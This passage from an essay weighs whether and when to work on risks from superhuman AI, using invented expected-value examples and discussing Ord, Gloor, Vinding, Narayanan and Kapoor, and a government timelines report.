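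Even so, 2,000 lives may be enough to make the work a priority. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same $1 million would save about 200 people. With these made-up figures, work on AI saves ten times as many lives if the probability is 10%, and it still saves more at any probability above 1%. Karnofsky reasoned similarly when he made AI a higher priority because of a 10% chance within 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept this kind of arithmetic. They write that a 10% chance of human extinction from AI over a few decades would obviously make it a top priority for society, and they object only that nobody can justify the 10%.

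Near-certainty isn't enough either. If the extra $1 million secured only one part in 5 million, because the field already had plenty of money or because nobody knew what would help, the value would be 198 lives at 99% and 20 lives at 10%. The health charities would be slightly better in the first case and ten times better in the second. An estimate of D can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which matters more than the roughly tenfold difference between 10% and 99%.

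Estimates of the stakes can also go wrong. If someone values all the people who might ever live, S becomes so large that almost any P above zero makes AI the top priority. Better forecasts and most other evidence would then make no difference to the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

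Pessimism about humanity's survival tends to weaken the case for reducing existential risk, according to Thorstad's (2022) *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which extends a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century. At a risk of 20%, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and at 1%, it can expect 99. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then adds an average of a twentieth of a century in the first case and a whole century in the second. A pessimist can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger will soon pass. Gloor needs a similar argument, because he bases his very large estimate of the stakes on the idea that a superintelligent system could keep its goals for millions of years.

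### How long the work has an effect

The value of P depends on the work as well as on AI. Suppose again that superhuman AI has a 1% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, so that it is certain to arrive eventually. If a piece of work loses 5% of its remaining effect each year, the probability to use in the formula is

P = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95)

or about 17%. This adds up the chances of arrival in each future year, counting each year for less as the work goes out of date. If the work loses 20% of its effect each year, P is about 5%. Only work that never goes out of date gets the full 100%.

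Gloor argues that people who want to affect the distant future don't have to predict it in detail, as long as they build institutions that can respond to it. He gives examples of work that lasted. The United States still uses a constitution from the eighteenth century, and the founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent another world war but influenced the charter of the United Nations. But these examples are famous because they lasted, and most organisations and research programmes don't.

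### The asteroid and the case for starting early

Harris and Gloor would start preparing decades early because nobody knows how long the preparations will take. Stuart Russell makes the same point in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he says that if astronomers found a large asteroid that was going to hit Earth in 50 years, nobody would suggest waiting until year 49 to work on a solution.

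Waiting to prepare for superhuman AI can lower the chance of being ready in time. Suppose superhuman AI is 50 years away, and preparing for it will take 10, 30 or 60 years, each equally likely. If people start now, they have a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. If they wait 25 years, they finish in time only if preparation takes 10 years, so the chance falls to one-third. They therefore have a reason to start now even if they only think preparation might take long. But if superhuman AI were 500 years away, waiting 25 years wouldn't reduce their chance of finishing in time.

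The asteroid comparison is a good argument against always putting off distant problems, but it makes early work on AI look easier than it is. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's size and path, so engineers would know what they had to deflect, and their early work would still be relevant decades later. Nobody knows what the first superhuman AI will be like. Gloor argues that people can prepare for a technology in advance, citing the physicist Leo Szilard, who lobbied for precautions about nuclear bombs well before anyone had built one. But Szilard had a specific mechanism in mind, the nuclear chain reaction, and he was only about a decade early.

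### What to do early and what to leave

Toby Ord examined this problem in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He lists five effects that make a given amount of work more or less valuable depending on when people do it:

| Effect | Better early or late? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Late | People understand a problem better as it gets closer |
| Course setting | Early | The sooner people correct a wrong direction, the less effort they waste |
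| Self-improvement | Early | A new skill or a better-run organisation is useful for longer |
| Growth | Early | Invested money and new recruits multiply over time |
| Serial depth | Early | Some research has stages that people can't do at the same time |

He thinks nearsightedness could easily make specific research done now worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because the researcher may be working on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or on something that others would have done anyway with better tools. He thinks that work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much early on, and that an hour spent recruiting people might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. He is least sure about the effect of serial depth, since the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

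So Harris and Gloor can be right that people should start early, even if much of the technical work is better left until later. Based on Müller and Bostrom's poll, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended spending the next decade mainly on building up people, money and influence. He made exceptions for early research that could show whether a risk is real, attract other academics to the subject, or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold its members.

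His numbers are rough guesses, but the history of AI since then supports his point about nearsightedness. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, dates from 2017, so a safety researcher in 2014 couldn't have studied how such a model behaves. They could still have done useful work on general questions, such as how to specify a goal for a machine, and some people who did later trained others. But by Ord's classification, much of that benefit came from growth and course setting.

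### Vinding on the alternatives

People can prepare for superhuman AI without working on AI. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding describes people who move quickly from believing that AI will dominate the future to concluding that they should do technical safety research, especially on scenarios in which AI improves very fast. He thinks this skips several steps. AI might come to dominate gradually over centuries, or power might be spread across many systems, with no single one to make safe. Even if one system took control, people would have to guess years in advance which one it would be.

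He suggests two other approaches. People could save money and build movements now, then use those resources when they know more, much as Ord recommends. Or they could try to improve the conditions in which AI will develop, such as public values, institutions and relations between countries. He says the premise alone doesn't favour technical research or work on AI regulation, but he doesn't call either a mistake.

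In his critique of Gloor, Vinding also asks whether altruists have thought hard enough about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative they give up. Gloor compares AI with charity that has effects over years or decades and finds that AI has much higher stakes. Vinding points out that altruists can influence the distant future in other ways. If humans spread through space without handing control to AI, for example in a race between the United States and China, they could also cause enormous suffering. The stakes would then be similar, so the comparison would depend on how likely each future is and how much anyone can do about it.

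To show how far apart he and Gloor are, Vinding imagines Gloor's argument as eight steps, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. The figures he assigns to Gloor, 93% to 99% per step, make the whole scenario about 77% likely. His own much lower figures make it about 1 in 25 million. He says he picked the exact numbers more or less at random, but that they roughly reflect the difference in their views. If every step has a 75% chance, the total is about 10%, and Vinding thinks even a 10% chance would not support putting the scenario above all others.

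That conclusion doesn't follow from the 10% alone, since the stakes could make a 10% scenario the best to work on. Vinding's better argument is that actions that help in many moderately important futures may do more good than actions aimed at one extreme future. Suppose one project helps only in a future with a 10% chance and stakes of 100, while another helps in futures with a combined chance of 60% and stakes of 30. If both projects secure the same fraction of the stakes, the second has 1.8 times the expected value.

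Gloor and Vinding agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Gloor says further study is needed on whether to target AI narrowly or choose a broader strategy, and Vinding agrees with nearly all of Gloor's proposals for reducing future suffering. They mainly disagree about whether futures controlled by a single superintelligent system deserve most of the attention.

### What inevitability does to the options

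People can try to affect whether superhuman AI arrives, or how well it turns out if it does. Let q be the chance that people build it, and let G be how much better or worse the world would be on average if they did. The expected effect on the world is q × G, and a small change in it is approximately

Δq × G + q × ΔG

where Δ means "the change in". The left-hand term is the value of making superhuman AI less likely, or more likely if G is positive. The right-hand term is the value of improving how it turns out. If superhuman AI is inevitable, Δq is zero whatever anyone does, so prevention is worthless. At the same time q is 1, which makes work on improving the outcome look as valuable as it possibly can.

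Suppose that q is 80% and G is −10, so superhuman AI would be bad on balance. With a year's work, a campaigner could either lower q by one percentage point, which is worth 0.1, or raise G by 0.1, which is worth 0.08, so prevention is slightly better. If she wrongly assumes that superhuman AI is inevitable, she will value prevention at 0 and improving the outcome at 0.1, and choose the less useful work. Conversely, if her campaign could not change q, she would waste the year by treating superhuman AI as preventable.

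This is the bias behind Borretti's complaint that safety researchers have stopped considering prevention. Russell's two comparisons differ in the same way, since people would try to stop an approaching asteroid but would prepare to receive aliens who had sent a message. Both would be on their way whether or not anyone acted, but superhuman AI will arrive only if people build it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that scientists can sensibly estimate the chance of an asteroid impact while ignoring what people might do about it, but that the same method would put the chance of superhuman AI at zero.

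Even if superhuman AI is certain to arrive eventually, people may be able to delay it. In the example where preparation might take 10, 30 or 60 years, delaying superhuman AI from year 25 to year 35 would raise the chance of being ready from one-third to two-thirds. Anyone who accepts Harris's argument about unknown preparation time therefore has a reason to value delay, unless delay would do serious harm, such as by postponing new medicines for years.

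Assuming that superhuman AI can't be prevented can also keep people from looking for ways to prevent it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord says that many people who think an AI agreement between the United States and China would be impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, he says, each side wanted proof that the other was getting rid of its bombers, and someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, where the other side could see them from the air. Governments might similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips.

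Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it. He prefers this to a "pause", a word that implies development will restart by default. He acknowledges that a moratorium could backfire if companies kept accumulating chips and gathered just below the limit, ready to race once it was lifted. His bomber example shows that clever verification is possible, but bombers are large and easy to count, unlike computer programs.

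People can also use inevitability to justify building superhuman AI themselves. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a more recent essay by Ord, says that Anthropic and other companies reason that powerful AI may be coming soon, so they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and that they then speed up its development. If such a company expects its rivals to build superhuman AI anyway, it will count the benefits of its safety work but not the harm of speeding up the race.

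### Deciding without a trusted number

If nobody can justify a precise probability, one solution is to choose actions that don't depend much on it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of AI risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A commenter agrees with the principle but asks whether policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

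An example with invented payoffs shows what this principle can miss. Suppose a government can do nothing, train experts to test AI systems, or start an emergency programme of restrictions:

| Option | Value if superhuman AI arrives early | Value if it arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Train experts | 60 | 10 |
| Emergency programme | 100 | −30 |

Whatever the probability, training experts is better than doing nothing, so Narayanan and Kapoor's principle supports it. But the emergency programme has the highest expected value if the chance of an early arrival is above 50%. A government that considered only policies that help in every case would never choose that programme, even with excellent evidence that superhuman AI was close. The example also shows that a rough probability can be enough, because someone who is sure that the chance is between 5% and 40% should train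 experts wherever in that range it falls.

Sarma and colleagues discuss the argument that governments should plan for superhuman AI to arrive early because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If governments prepare for the early 2030s and it arrives in 2050, they will still have the experts and testing facilities. If they wait and it arrives in the early 2030s, dangerous systems could be in use without safeguards. The report also warns that rushed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. Taken to an extreme, the argument for early preparation could justify almost any precaution, because people can always point to a possible catastrophe.

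The report recommends prioritising investments that are useful in any scenario and matching the timing of other policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests before release, and should assume the shorter plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments need to set up the programmes beforehand because legislation takes years.

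Sarma and colleagues also say that support for domestic AI research should continue whatever the timeline. This support is less neutral than testing AI systems because it may bring superhuman AI closer. Someone who wants to prevent or delay superhuman AI would not consider this support useful in every scenario.

They suggest triggers for reassessing plans as new evidence arrives. For example, planners who expect a late arrival should reconsider if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. This is a good way to act without agreeing on a probability, because people with different forecasts can agree in advance on what would change their minds. But the triggers depend on accurate measurements, and METR's current tasks are too short to show reliably whether an AI system has passed the software trigger.

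Sarma and colleagues warn against making such triggers automatic. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, but no single achievement has changed policy dramatically. They conclude that officials should use the indicators to inform their judgement instead of committing to a response in advance. One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that officials will keep explaining away each new achievement unless they have committed in advance to respond.

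### How short forecasts change the case

The researchers Harris was answering were reassured by the thought that superhuman AI was 50 or 100 years away. Far fewer forecasters now expect so long a wait. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that a forecast of 10 to 20 years counted as short before ChatGPT, while some people known for long forecasts now say 10 or 20 years. If the wait is that short, the case for acting now depends much less on work that lasts for generations.

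Forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive soon also change which work is best. If a movement grows by 10% a year, one early recruit becomes about 11 members after 25 years but only 1.6 after five. It is also easier to foresee which direct work will be useful, because researchers can study systems that may closely resemble the first superhuman AI. By Ord's 2014 reasoning, people who expect superhuman AI within five years should do more direct work and less recruiting.

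Ord doesn't think people should plan only for an early arrival. In *Broad Timelines* he gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He compares an official who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

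He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same calculation for other probabilities shows how much better a five-year project has to be than one that pays off immediately:

| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the project keeps | How many times better it must be |
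|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

Founding a research field or an international institution might well be ten times as valuable as the best quick project, so even someone with a very short forecast can have good reason to do it. But quick projects have an advantage that the table leaves out. Ord expects more people to join AI safety later, which makes direct work worth more now, and in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepts that the arrival date is very uncertain but thinks most people should focus on an early arrival.

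A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive soon can also weaken the case for acting. If it were certain to arrive in six months, P would be close to 100% for any work that took effect before then, but very little could be done in that time. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as some company leaders expect. They conclude that people should begin immediately and prioritize whatever they can finish quickly.

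In the interview with Wiblin, Ord recommends that governments and the safety community make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, while individuals specialise. An official who can strengthen a safety rule this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should usually take it. He warns that people may avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made years of their work useless. Even if they came to regret such a project, it could still have been the best choice given what they knew when they started.
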